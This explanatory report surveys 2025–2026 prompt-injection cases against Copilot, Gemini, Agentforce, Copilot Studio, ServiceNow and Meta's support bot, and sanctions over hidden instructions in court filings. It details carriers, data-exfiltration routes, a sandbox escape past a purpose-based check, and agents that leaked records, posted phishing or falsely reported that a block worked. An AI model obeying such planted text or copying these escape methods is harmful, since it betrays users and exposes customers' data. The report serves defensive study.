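Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter flaw on 17 September, the generated files flaw on 11 November and the image address flaw on 15 November. The first fix took between four and seven weeks, and the other two took roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Microsoft had taken about four months to fix EchoLeak. When Infosecurity Magazine wrote about ReLeak, only the code interpreter flaw had a public CVE record, so outsiders could not yet check Microsoft's description or rating of the other two.

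Cato said it was not aware of any affected customers. Researchers built these attacks and reported them to Microsoft, but *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the researchers hackers and refers to a "campaign" in its coverage of the findings.

The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They accept that Microsoft's defences have improved, but argue that Copilot has also gained more ways to act, each of which can become a way for data to leave. The flaws support that argument, as two of the three methods of sending data out used Copilot's ability to create files and run code, which EchoLeak did not use. The third used an image address, as EchoLeak had, but with Bing in place of Teams.

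It's harder to tell whether attacks on Copilot have become more difficult. A team that uses AI agents to test many prompts may find flaws it would have missed by hand. If the agents failed thousands of times before they succeeded, Microsoft's defences have improved more than the researchers' verdict suggests. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many attempts the agents made. Cato also sells products that protect AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that Microsoft's own protection is inadequate.

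### A document that lets the attacker keep asking

The attacker could not change the instructions in the EchoLeak email after sending it. ChatMate, an attack from the data security company Rubrik, gave the attacker a live connection to the victim's Copilot. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how the attacker could send Copilot a request, read the full answer and then decide what to ask next. The victim only had to give Copilot the attacker's document and ask a question about it.

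Hidden text in the document instructed Copilot to run a program in its code interpreter. Copilot had a check to block programs that seemed to be inspecting the environment they ran in, but the check relied on each program's apparent purpose, and Lahav found a way to disguise the program's real purpose. Another flaw then gave the program full control inside the sandbox.

The program still had to escape the sandbox. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, an account of a press briefing that Lahav gave in Tokyo in November 2026, explains how it did. The software that runs sandboxes on Microsoft's Azure cloud had a path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-32193, which let a program name a file location outside the area it was supposed to stay in. The program used this flaw to reach the machine that the sandbox ran on. Unlike the sandbox, that machine had an internet connection, which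 the program used to connect Copilot to the attacker. Lahav blamed the escape on the sandbox exposing more to attack than it needed to.

Rubrik showed the result in a demonstration lasting about 35 seconds. The victim uploads an ordinary-looking document. On another screen, the attacker asks the victim's Copilot to write out every document that contains a password and to summarise personal meetings, and Copilot does so. The victim sees only a harmless answer about the uploaded document. An attacker with this kind of connection can search the victim's files for as long as it lasts, whereas a single image address can hold only a password or a few lines of text.

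Lahav calls this kind of attack "remote prompt execution" and says ChatMate is the first publicly documented example. He acknowledges that Reprompt, an earlier attack by the security company Varonis, also chose each instruction based on Copilot's previous answer. But Reprompt used Copilot's normal internet access, while ChatMate broke out of a sandbox that had none. He also says that Varonis did not publicly demonstrate a connection that let a person ask anything they liked.

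Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft rated its severity 8.8. Microsoft paid a $48,000 reward and fixed the flaw on its own servers in April, so customers did not have to do anything. HeadTopics describes Rubrik's demonstration but does not mention criminals using ChatMate.

The April fix did not prevent every escape from the sandbox. Cato reported another way out of the code interpreter between late July and late August. The two flaws have different CVE numbers, so the second was probably a separate fault and not the result of an incomplete repair. Within about six months, two teams had found that a supposedly isolated program could reach the internet. A company that relies on this isolation also relies on Microsoft to have secured every layer beneath the sandbox.

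### A calendar entry can carry data in both directions

Data can also leave without a web request. In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw in Google's assistant, Gemini, that an attacker could exploit by sending a meeting invitation with instructions in its description. Dataconomy (2026) explains that nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then loaded all the relevant events, including the attacker's. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the planted text made Gemini summarize the victim's private meetings in a new calendar event that the attacker could read.

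The victim had to ask Gemini an ordinary question but did not have to click a link or approve the new event. SecurityWeek says the attack works without user interaction and Dataconomy says the victim triggers it, but the two accounts differ only in wording.

Gemini's design had two faults. It treated a description written by an outsider as instructions, and it could copy private details into an event that the outsider could see. Filtering out links and images would not have helped, because the answer did not need to contain either. The same weakness could exist wherever an assistant can write to anything outsiders can read, such as a shared document or a chat channel with guests from another company.

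According to CyberInsider, Google confirmed the flaw and added protections against it. The published accounts describe research by Miggo, not an attack on one of Google's customers.

Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* describes how other researchers sent calendar invitations with instructions in the event title. When the user asked Gemini what was on that day, it read the instructions, and the researchers could then take email and control smart-home devices. Google says it has fixed that flaw too. Calendar invitations are convenient for attackers because people expect them from outside their company and often ask an assistant what is in their diary.

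### Attacks that begin with a link

Some attacks on Copilot begin when the victim clicks a link that opens the real Copilot with a request already filled in, as the "Summarize with AI" buttons do. Varonis' *CoSnitch* identifies this one-click pattern in three flaws the company disclosed in 2026: Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch.

*Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that could take a user's personal data after a single click. Once the user clicked, the attacker's server kept sending Copilot further instructions, and Lahav explains that each one could depend on Copilot's previous answer. Inspecting the original link would therefore not reveal everything Copilot would be asked. Taler presents the attack as a discovery by Varonis researchers, not as one they caught in progress.

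The SearchLeak flaw affected Copilot Enterprise Search, which employees use to find information in their company's emails, calendars and files. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, lists login verification codes, email messages and meeting details among the data the flaw could expose. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that Copilot works with the user's permissions, so an attacker could obtain anything the victim was allowed to see. An employee with access to far more than their job requires would be an especially useful target.

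SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* divides the attack into three stages, each of which depended on a separate fault:

- Copilot treated the search text in the link as an instruction when it should have been only something to look up. It could therefore search for private data and put what it found into an image address.
- Copilot displayed its answer piece by piece as the model produced it. Clubic's *Comment Microsoft 365 Copilot a pu transformer Bing en relais d’exfiltration* explains that the code meant to disable the image ran too late, when the browser might already have begun to load it.
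- The content security policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch an address that the attacker supplied. The private data then appeared in the records of the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) on its own servers in early June 2026. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, there were no known reports of attacks using it, and Clubic notes that Varonis reported none either.

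An attacker who relies on a link has to persuade someone to click it, but can then choose what Copilot searches for and when. The timing matters for login codes, which soon expire. The EchoLeak email did not require the employee to make a mistake, but weeks might have passed before an employee asked a suitable question, and the context might then have contained nothing of value.

The difference also affects how a company can protect itself. Employees can learn to be careful with links, but the SearchLeak link led to a genuine Microsoft site, which made it harder for people and filters to recognise as malicious. Security staff can search old messages for Copilot links with unusually long or strange search text, as ThaiCERT and Clubic advise. An email like EchoLeak's is much harder to find because it can look like ordinary office correspondence. Being careful with links doesn't help either,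 because the employee may never have opened the email.

### The cases compared

SearchLeak represents the link attacks in this table. The other flaws used an email, a document or a meeting invitation to carry the instructions.

| Flaw | Carrier | What the victim does | How the data leaves | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asks Copilot a question that retrieves the email | Image address, through Teams | May 2025 |
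| ReLeak, image address | Email | Makes a request for which Copilot processes the email | Image address, through Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, generated file | Email | Makes a request for which Copilot processes the email | Link in a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, which Microsoft's background processes follow | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | Email | Makes a request for which Copilot processes the email | Program that contacts an outside server | 17 September 2026 |
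| ChatMate | Document | Uploads the document and asks about it | Continuing connection from the machine beneath the sandbox | April 2026 |
| Gemini calendar flaw | Meeting invitation | Asks Gemini about their schedule | New calendar event | Google introduced countermeasures; the accounts give no date |
| SearchLeak | Link | Clicks the link | Image address, through Bing | Early June 2026 |

Three of the seven routes used an image address that a Microsoft service passed on. Microsoft fixed the Teams route by May 2025, but SearchLeak then used Bing. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June 2026, and within about eleven weeks Cato reported another attack that sent data through Bing. It is unclear from the published accounts whether both attacks used the same Bing function, but the June fix did not stop Bing from passing private data to an attacker. Clubic recommends reviewing every site on the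 approved list that can fetch an address supplied by someone else, which would deal with this kind of relay more thoroughly than blocking one attack at a time.

None of these accounts identifies a company that lost data to criminals through one of the flaws. Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak is stronger than Cato's about ReLeak. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and it could look for traces of the attack because it runs both Copilot and the Teams service that passed the data on. Cato said only that it knew of no affected customers, and a security company cannot see into most Microsoft customers' systems. Victims might not know either, since they may see a normal answer and at most a broken image.

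## What can a stranger do to a CRM system or support bot through a form, ticket or email?

A stranger who fills in a company's web form, opens a support ticket or emails its service bot can plant instructions where an AI tool with access to customer records will read them. Researchers have used such text to make these tools leak customer data, post phishing messages to staff and pass requests to other agents. EchoLeak exploited the same weakness in an office assistant. A company can keep outside email away from an office assistant if it accepts the drawbacks, but a sales or support tool has to read text from strangers because it exists to handle their enquiries.

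Much of this text ends up in a customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where a business records its dealings with customers. A CRM typically holds names, phone numbers and email addresses, past orders and complaints, call notes, and the value of each sale under negotiation. A lead is someone who has shown interest but hasn't yet bought anything.

A CRM is also more predictable than the context of an office assistant. Businesses that use the same product have much the same tables, so an attacker can ask for leads or accounts without having seen the victim's system. Many of the records are about people outside the company, who may not know that an AI tool can read those records.

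### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Salesforce, a large CRM supplier, sells Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. On 28 July 2025, Noma Security reported a flaw in Agentforce and named it ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. The flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that puts an enquiry form on a public website and turns each submission into a lead in the CRM.

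Suppose a company that sells packing machines has such a form, with boxes for a name, an email address and a description of what the visitor needs. A stranger enters a plausible name and email address, then writes instructions for an AI agent in the description box. The form accepts them because customers need to be free to describe their needs in their own words. Salesforce saves the submission as a new lead, and nothing else happens yet.

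Some days later, a salesperson doing routine work asks Agentforce to go through the latest enquiries. The agent reads the stranger's description along with the others. If the model follows the planted instructions, the agent does what the salesperson asked and also searches the CRM for details of other leads, even though the stranger has never logged in to Salesforce.

The agent sent the details out in the address of an image, as in EchoLeak. Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the browser from contacting an attacker's server, but its list of approved sites still included a domain connected with Salesforce whose registration had expired. Anyone could buy it for as little as $5. According to Willison (2025), the researchers registered the domain and showed lead data arriving in their server's logs.

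The policy approved a domain name without checking who currently owned it. The name was for sale, so the policy allowed the browser to send customer data to a stranger. In EchoLeak, by contrast, Microsoft still owned the trusted service, but the service would forward requests to anyone.

Salesforce took back control of the domain and corrected its list. On 8 September 2025 it also began enforcing Trusted URLs, which stops Agentforce from producing links to sites that a customer's administrator hasn't approved. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that administrators had to list every outside site their agents needed or risk disrupting their service. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

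Salesforce described Trusted URLs as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The fix blocked one route out of the CRM but did not change the form, the lead or the agent's tendency to follow instructions, so planted text could still reach the agent and control it. A lead planted before September would also still be there, so Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* repeats the advice to search existing records for unusual submissions.

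*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes Noma as a specialist in securing companies' data and AI models. Noma therefore had a commercial reason to publicise the danger, but Salesforce confirmed its report and issued patches. Ravia, who led the team behind EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of that attack aimed at Salesforce, and that he expected more such flaws in agents that rely on retrieval.

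### SalesBleed uses the same form a year later

On 24 September 2026, almost a year after Noma's announcement, researchers at the security company Zenity published another attack on Agentforce, which they called SalesBleed. As Poireault (2026) describes it in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the attack begins the same way as ForcedLeak. A stranger submits a Web-to-Lead form, and an agent later treats the text in the lead as instructions.

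The first fix had made the safety of the whole system depend on one check, Trusted URLs, which was supposed to stop the data from leaving. But the check mishandled some web addresses and let links to unapproved sites through, so Agentforce could take information from the leads and accounts tables and put it in an image address that led to the attacker.

Poireault reports that the data left through DNS, the directory that computers use to find a website by its name. A browser looks up the name before it contacts the site, and the lookup can reach a server that the name's owner controls. Private text placed in the name can therefore reach an attacker even if the browser never loads the image.

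Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked some content even though the request carrying the data had already gone out. An employee who sees such a notice will think the safeguard worked and has little reason to report anything. SearchLeak had a similar timing flaw, because Copilot disabled the image too late.

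SalesBleed also used Slack, a workplace chat program that companies can connect to Agentforce. When someone posts a link, Slack fetches the linked page to show a preview. If an agent posts a link to the attacker's server with customer data in the address, Slack sends the data there without anyone clicking. In the ReLeak attack, Microsoft's background processes did much the same with links in generated files.

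Another fault let a stranger reach employees through Agentforce. Its ready-made action for replying in a Slack conversation could post without asking for confirmation or clearly showing who had prompted the message. An attacker could use it to put a phishing message into a discussion among colleagues. Everyone in the conversation could see that message, whereas the false alerts that Permiso demonstrated in Copilot reached only the employee who asked for a summary.

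A year earlier, Salesforce had tried to prevent unapproved actions. Its *Security Advisories* for 14 and 25 August 2025 list ten actions that would need human confirmation because of the risk of prompt injection, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and updating a customer's contact details. In the second, Salesforce said it was applying this requirement to all standard Agentforce actions. The Slack reply was also part of a standard set, according to Antipov, but it did not require confirmation in 2026. Salesforce may have introduced it after the advisory or overlooked it. Either way, a confirmation rule protects a company only if it covers each new action added to an agent.

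The planted lead also stays in the CRM, and Antipov notes that every new request about it gives the instructions another chance to work. A language model doesn't always respond to the same text in the same way, so instructions that fail at first may succeed when a different employee opens the same enquiry later, even if the attacker sends nothing more.

In its demonstration, Zenity extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The company argues in its report that an attacker could have used the planted text to request anything the agent's search tool could reach, which in a typical CRM includes accounts and contacts. Antipov adds that the agent worked within the permissions of the employee using it. A junior salesperson who can see only one region's customers would expose fewer records than a manager with access to all of them.

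Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. Poireault writes that the Trusted URLs check was fixed on 18 August, and Antipov writes that the fix was confirmed a day later. The agent's Slack messages were properly attributed by 20 August, and by 21 September Zenity had confirmed that the whole attack no longer worked. Risky actions in Slack now need the user's confirmation by default. Neither Poireault nor Antipov reports an attack on a real Salesforce customer.

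Zenity expects the same exposure beyond Salesforce, in any agent that reads records submitted by outsiders, shows links or images to its users, and can query sensitive data. These conditions are close to Willison's lethal trifecta, with the links and images serving as the means of sending data out. A CRM agent meets the other two conditions as soon as a company connects it to a public form.

### Leaks by email in Agentforce and Copilot Studio

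Trusted URLs restricts web addresses, but an agent that can send email can leak data without one. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed a flaw in Agentforce that allowed this. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that a public lead form accepted any text from people who had not logged in, and that the agent treated text planted there as a trusted request. The agent then sent data about leads by email.

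Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default before an agent sends email, according to Claw Times, a little-known news site that cites VentureBeat. Confirmation protects against data leaving by email more broadly than repairing one form would. But it depends on an employee noticing that a message contains the wrong data or has the wrong recipient, and it is of little use for agents that companies have set up to work unsupervised.

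Capsule's other finding, ShareLeak, concerned Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents without writing code. Text that an attacker submitted through a SharePoint form could trigger actions the company had connected to the agent and send customer data to the attacker's email address. The flaw is CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5. Capsule reported it on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026.

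CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) treats the two findings as examples of one problem, and they do share a design fault. In both cases, the form's designer expected a person to read the answers, so the form didn't limit what they could contain. The company later gave the answers to an agent that could act on them. Connecting an agent can turn a previously harmless form into a security risk without any change to the form itself.

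It's less clear how well Microsoft's repair worked. Claw Times claims that data could still leave after the January patch, but this is unconfirmed. The evidence that attackers exploited the flaws outside the laboratory is also doubtful. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, treats them as exploited in practice, but its text is AI-generated and carries a warning not to take it as the OECD's official view. Security Boulevard writes only that attackers could have leaked data.

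### Support tickets and service agents

Unlike a sales form, a support desk gives the attacker a reply. Cato Networks demonstrated the danger in June 2025 with Jira Service Management, Atlassian's program for handling customer support tickets. An outsider submitted a ticket with planted instructions. A support engineer asked an AI assistant connected to the company's Atlassian systems to deal with the ticket. The assistant followed the outsider's instructions, used the engineer's access to collect internal data, and wrote the data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

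The leak required no web address or email, so a filter for links would not have stopped it. The assistant could write somewhere the attacker could see, as Gemini could when it copied private meetings into a calendar event. The fault in the Jira case was letting text from outside the company direct an assistant with an insider's access. A company could reduce the risk by limiting the assistant to the ticket it is working on, or by having the engineer check each reply before the customer sees it.

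A service agent that answers email by itself can act without waiting for an engineer. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, describes one that McKinsey built with Copilot Studio and that Microsoft presented on YouTube as an example for other businesses. To answer customers, it searched internal documents and data systems. Zenity built a copy of this agent and emailed it instructions. The copy replied with customer data from Salesforce.

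*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025), Zenity's own account of the test, calls the result "full data exfiltration". Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) is more sceptical. It expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because too many of them exaggerate, but calls this one sobering. It also notes that the agent was a replica. The test therefore shows that a design promoted by Microsoft was unsafe, but not that McKinsey or any of its clients lost data.

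Mitchell reports that Microsoft patched the flaw, but a patch to Copilot Studio can't remove the risk in the agent's design. The EchoLeak email took effect only when someone asked a suitable question, whereas an agent that answers every incoming email starts work as soon as the attacker's message arrives. The attacker can see from the reply whether the attempt succeeded and, if it didn't, try again with different wording.

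Some companies divide support work among several AI agents. One might read a ticket, another look up the customer's records, and a third update the system. ServiceNow, whose software runs many large companies' support desks, lets such agents call on one another. Aaron Costello, head of research on cloud software at the security company AppOmni, tested what happens when a ticket contains planted instructions. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that he asked for private data from someone else's ticket.

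The agent that read his ticket had a simple task, such as sorting tickets into categories, and could not carry out the request alone. It passed the request to agents that could, such as one with access to customer records and one able to send email. A company might have given the ticket reader few permissions because it handles text from strangers, but that precaution fails if it can get help from agents with more permissions. The three conditions of the lethal trifecta can be spread across several agents, so a company has to consider what its agents can do together.

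ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working "as designed". It did not treat the behaviour as a vulnerability, but it revised its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, crediting AppOmni. Communication between agents remained on by default. Costello thinks companies should have to switch it on themselves. He also considers human approval the only real fix, but concedes that it would undercut the automation customers are paying for.

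ServiceNow sells cooperation between agents, and its system would do much less if each agent worked alone. But a customer who keeps the default setting may not know that a ticket from outside can reach an agent that sends email. A compromise would be to let agents cooperate only within certain groups, so that the one reading outside tickets can't call the one that sends messages. Companies would have to define these groups themselves, and poorly chosen groups would either block useful work or still allow data to leak.

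AppOmni also found a ServiceNow flaw called BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), which some accounts confuse with the ticket case. ServiceNow failed to check identity properly, so an outsider who knew an employee's email address could pose as that employee and give orders to the company's AI agents. The system accepted the orders as coming from someone entitled to give them, so the attacker didn't have to trick a model with planted text, and a better injection classifier would not have stopped the attack. Better identity checks would not stop the ticket attack, which relies on planted text.

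### Email from the company's own address

Service bots often confirm enquiries or answer questions by email from the company's real address. A stranger who can control both what the bot writes and whom it writes to can make the company send phishing messages. Intigriti, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, presented research on such bots at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026.

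These messages would be harder to detect than ordinary phishing. Email providers check whether a message came from the company named in its address, and a forgery often fails the check. A message from the bot passes because the company did send it. Customers who check the sender's address themselves would also find the correct one. The recipient may even be expecting the company to answer an open enquiry.

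The company can limit the damage without recognising planted text. It can configure the bot to reply only to the address given in the original enquiry, which prevents a stranger from choosing another recipient later. This doesn't help if the stranger entered someone else's address in the form. To guard against that, the company would need to confirm the address before replying or keep the enquirer's words and links out of the automatic reply.

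### When the attacker is the customer

In all the demonstrations with forms and tickets, an employee or an automatic process passed the stranger's text to the tool. The attackers who took over Instagram accounts in May and June 2026 dealt directly with the AI support assistant of Meta, Instagram's owner, so they did not have to hide instructions in a record and wait for someone to open it. This was a real attack in which people lost their accounts, whereas researchers carried out the CRM and support-desk leaks.

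The attacker in such a case is the assistant's user, and the victim is another customer who isn't part of the conversation, so verifying identity is much more important. A support assistant has to help people who are locked out of their accounts and can't log in to prove who they are. A thief will tell the same story as a genuine customer, so a language model can't confirm ownership by judging whether the story is plausible.

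The dependable remedy is to take that decision away from the model. The software that changes the account can require proof, such as a code sent to the email address already on file, and refuse the change without it, regardless of the assistant's output. Salesforce's agents now ask for confirmation in the chat before they reset a password. This helps protect an honest user from planted text, but it doesn't stop a thief who is using the chat, because the thief can confirm the request.

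Such a takeover was a direct prompt injection if the attacker's words made the assistant ignore Meta's instructions. If Meta had allowed the assistant to change accounts without adequate proof, it was not prompt injection, and the fault was in the instructions or permissions Meta gave the assistant.

Direct requests can also cost the operator money. In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable describes a test in which a travel-booking agent gave out payment card data and booked a trip for $0. The agent needed access to bookings, but it could also read other customers' details and set the price. A conventional booking site would take the price from a table that the customer can't edit. Tenable also warns that Copilot Studio lets employees build agents without programming. An employee who knows the business well may still not realise how much access the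 agent has.

### Harm to the company, its staff and its other customers

The same planted text can affect people in different ways. The table lists the direct harm each attack caused or could have caused.

| Case | Company | Staff | Other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Loses sales information | None shown | Lose contact details |
| SalesBleed | Loses names of prospects and deal sizes | Receive phishing in Slack | Lose contact details |
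| Capsule's findings | Loses sales information | None shown | Lose personal data |
| Jira demonstration | Loses internal data | None shown | Depends on what the engineer can read |
| Copilot Studio service agent | Loses its customer records | None shown | Lose personal data |
| ServiceNow ticket | Loses control of its agents | None shown | Lose the contents of their tickets |
| Tenable's booking agent | Sells a trip for $0 | None shown | Lose payment card data |
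| Meta's support assistant | Has to restore accounts | None shown | Lose their accounts |

The most valuable part of a company's CRM may be its record of unfinished sales. A rival who knows which businesses are about to buy, and at what price, can make each of them a slightly better offer, and the company might blame ordinary competition for the lost sales. A company can also lose these records without prompt injection. Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift, a sales chat program, after a security incident in August 2025, and Antipov recalls that a compromise of Gainsight's connections to Salesforce endangered many customers' data later that year. Those incidents involved outside software with access to the CRM and did not require misleading an AI model.

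Besides sending phishing messages, SalesBleed could cause employees to be wrongly suspected of insider theft. An agent that works with a salesperson's permissions may leave a record showing that the salesperson looked up hundreds of customers, and an investigator who doesn't know about the planted lead could blame the salesperson. To treat staff fairly, companies need logs that show which requests came from the employee and which the agent made in response to something it had read.

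Other customers have the least power to protect themselves, because they didn't choose the agent, can't change its settings and usually can't tell that it has read their records. A stolen history of orders and complaints can make later fraud more convincing, since a caller who knows what a customer bought and what went wrong with it sounds like the company's support desk. To warn affected customers, the company has to find out which records the agent sent. That can be difficult if its logs show only that an employee asked for a summary of new leads.

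## Can hidden text sway the AI tools of courts and law firms?

In a lawsuit, the other side's pleadings and much of the evidence come from an opponent with a reason to mislead, whereas a support desk may get only an occasional hostile ticket among thousands of honest ones. When a lawyer uses an AI tool to find weaknesses in the opponent's documents, the opponent's words enter the tool's context.

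Hidden text that distorts an AI tool's reading of a document can cost a client money without anyone noticing, because the loss looks like an ordinary defeat. Suppose a builder sues a homeowner over unpaid work, and the homeowner's lawyer asks an AI tool to list the invoices worth disputing. If planted text makes the tool leave one out, the lawyer may not contest it, leaving the homeowner to pay. This kind of omission is especially costly in some legal systems, such as Brazil's, where civil procedure generally presumes that a fact is true if the defendant does not contest it.

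Hiding text in a court filing is also risky for the person who does it, because a named person signs the filing and the court keeps it. In 2026, judges in Brazil and the United States punished people for it.

### The Parauapebas petition

A worker in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, sued for recognition as an employee, severance pay, overtime and a hazard supplement, in a claim worth about R$842,500. In white text on a white background, the worker's two lawyers had added an instruction to the petition for AI systems to contest it only superficially and not to challenge its documents, regardless of any other command.

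Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* presents this as an attack on the court's own tool, Galileu, but the sentence fits an AI tool used by the defendant's lawyer at least as well, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job. According to a translation quoted by Zeller in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, the judge found that the lawyers who filed the petition meant to influence any AI system used "by the opposing party or by the court itself".

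AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) reproduces a statement from the regional labour court that developed Galileu. According to the statement, the tool detected the hidden passages, alerted its user and kept the passages out of its processing. The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior, then examined the text himself before deciding what to do. The court was also promoting its own product, and the statement doesn't report how often Galileu misses a hidden command.

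The judge ruled on 12 May 2026. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso state bar association, quotes the ruling at length in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. The judge relied on two articles of Brazil's Civil Procedure Code, which labour courts can borrow. Article 5 requires everyone in a case to act in good faith, and Article 77 allows a fine of up to 20% of the claim's value for an act against the dignity of justice. He fined the two lawyers 10%, about R$84,250 or $16,000, with each liable for the whole sum. He also notified the bar association and the labour court's disciplinary office.

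The hidden sentence harmed nobody. The defendant never answered the claim, so there was no defence for an AI tool to weaken, and the worker won part of the case by default. The judge held that the offence was complete when the lawyers filed the document, whether or not it had any effect. But the lack of harm was one of his reasons for setting the fine at half the maximum.

He also had to explain why he could fine lawyers, since Article 77 normally leaves their discipline to the bar. In his view, that protection covers a lawyer's legitimate work for a client, and a lawyer who acts as an "agent of sabotage" loses it. Sagin finds this reasoning legally sound, but a higher court could read the exemption more literally. The client did not have to pay, because he had no part in drafting the petition. The bar association in Pará separately suspended the lawyers for 30 days, according to Estado de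 Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026).

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott represented himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against New York Bariatric Group over access to health records, privacy and discrimination. A filing in the case contained hidden instructions, in white 3-point type, for any AI model reading it to agree with the filing and to reverse a clerk's earlier refusal of one of Elliott's motions. Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* dates the filing to 26 July 2026.

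*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reading a filing on paper. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits "someone working for the court". Both say a person found the hidden instruction. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* adds that Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy. The instruction could not have changed the ruling, because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings.

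The court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him not to conceal text. He then hid jokes and a link to a video in further filings, including one on the morning of the hearing. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes his explanation from the decision. Elliott said some of the court's orders consisted only of the word "denied", so he had to audit the court to find out whether anyone was reading his filings.

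Elliott later told 404 Media that his instruction could have had only two outcomes: if the court had no AI reviewer, nobody would find the text, and if it had one, the text would reveal it. An audit would have needed only a harmless sign that software had read the filing, but Elliott's text also asked the software to take his side. Spader did not find the explanation credible.

The rules on AI in court that Connecticut adopted in 2026 covered AI output, such as citations to invented cases, but not text planted to corrupt someone else's tool. Spader therefore relied on older principles, including the requirement in sections 4-2(b) and 4-9 of Connecticut's Practice Book that people who file documents certify that they act in good faith. He also invoked the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

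He mainly compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side approaches the judge without the other side's knowledge. The defendant could not see the argument, so it could not answer it. Spader wrote that Elliott could have addressed any AI reader openly, "in plain, visible words", so the concealment was central to the offence. Like the Brazilian judge, he held that the attempt was enough. He cited the Parauapebas ruling as an illustration and used Google's Gemini to translate it.

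On 6 August, Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott must now bring paper filings to the court, but his case continues and he may still use AI to prepare them. Alston & Bird, a law firm, calls the sanction narrowly tailored and describes prompt injection as an inherently digital tactic. Elliott disagrees, since court staff could scan a paper filing that contains light-grey text. He has a point, because a program that converts scans to text might recover very faint or small print that a reader overlooks, although white letters would leave nothing on the paper.

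404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked, replied that it had noticed and ignored the hidden instruction. This was one informal trial of one product, on a motion that a judge had also rejected, so the result may not hold for a closer case or a different tool.

### More cases in Brazil

Hidden commands are a bigger concern in Brazil partly because its courts already use AI on a large scale. Sagin reports that by 2023 a national database called Codex held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents, converted to plain text for AI systems to use. A hidden sentence can reach a model through this text, but anyone who later searches the database can find it.

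In June 2026, a judge in the Brazilian state of Paraíba fined a lawyer R$32,800 over hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). The first case at the Supreme Federal Court, the country's highest, followed in September. According to Macia's *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (2026), a lawyer trying to save a public employee's appointment had twice hidden the same passage of more than 400 words, which set out his best arguments and suggested the outcome. The court's technology department alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin, who said he did not use AI to analyze cases.

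The lawyer admitted what he had done and said his client knew nothing about it. He said he had acted in distress because the lower courts had not examined his point. Like Elliott, he believed the courts had not properly read what he wrote. Neither man's explanation persuaded the judges, but people have less reason to suspect this when a court explains its decisions.

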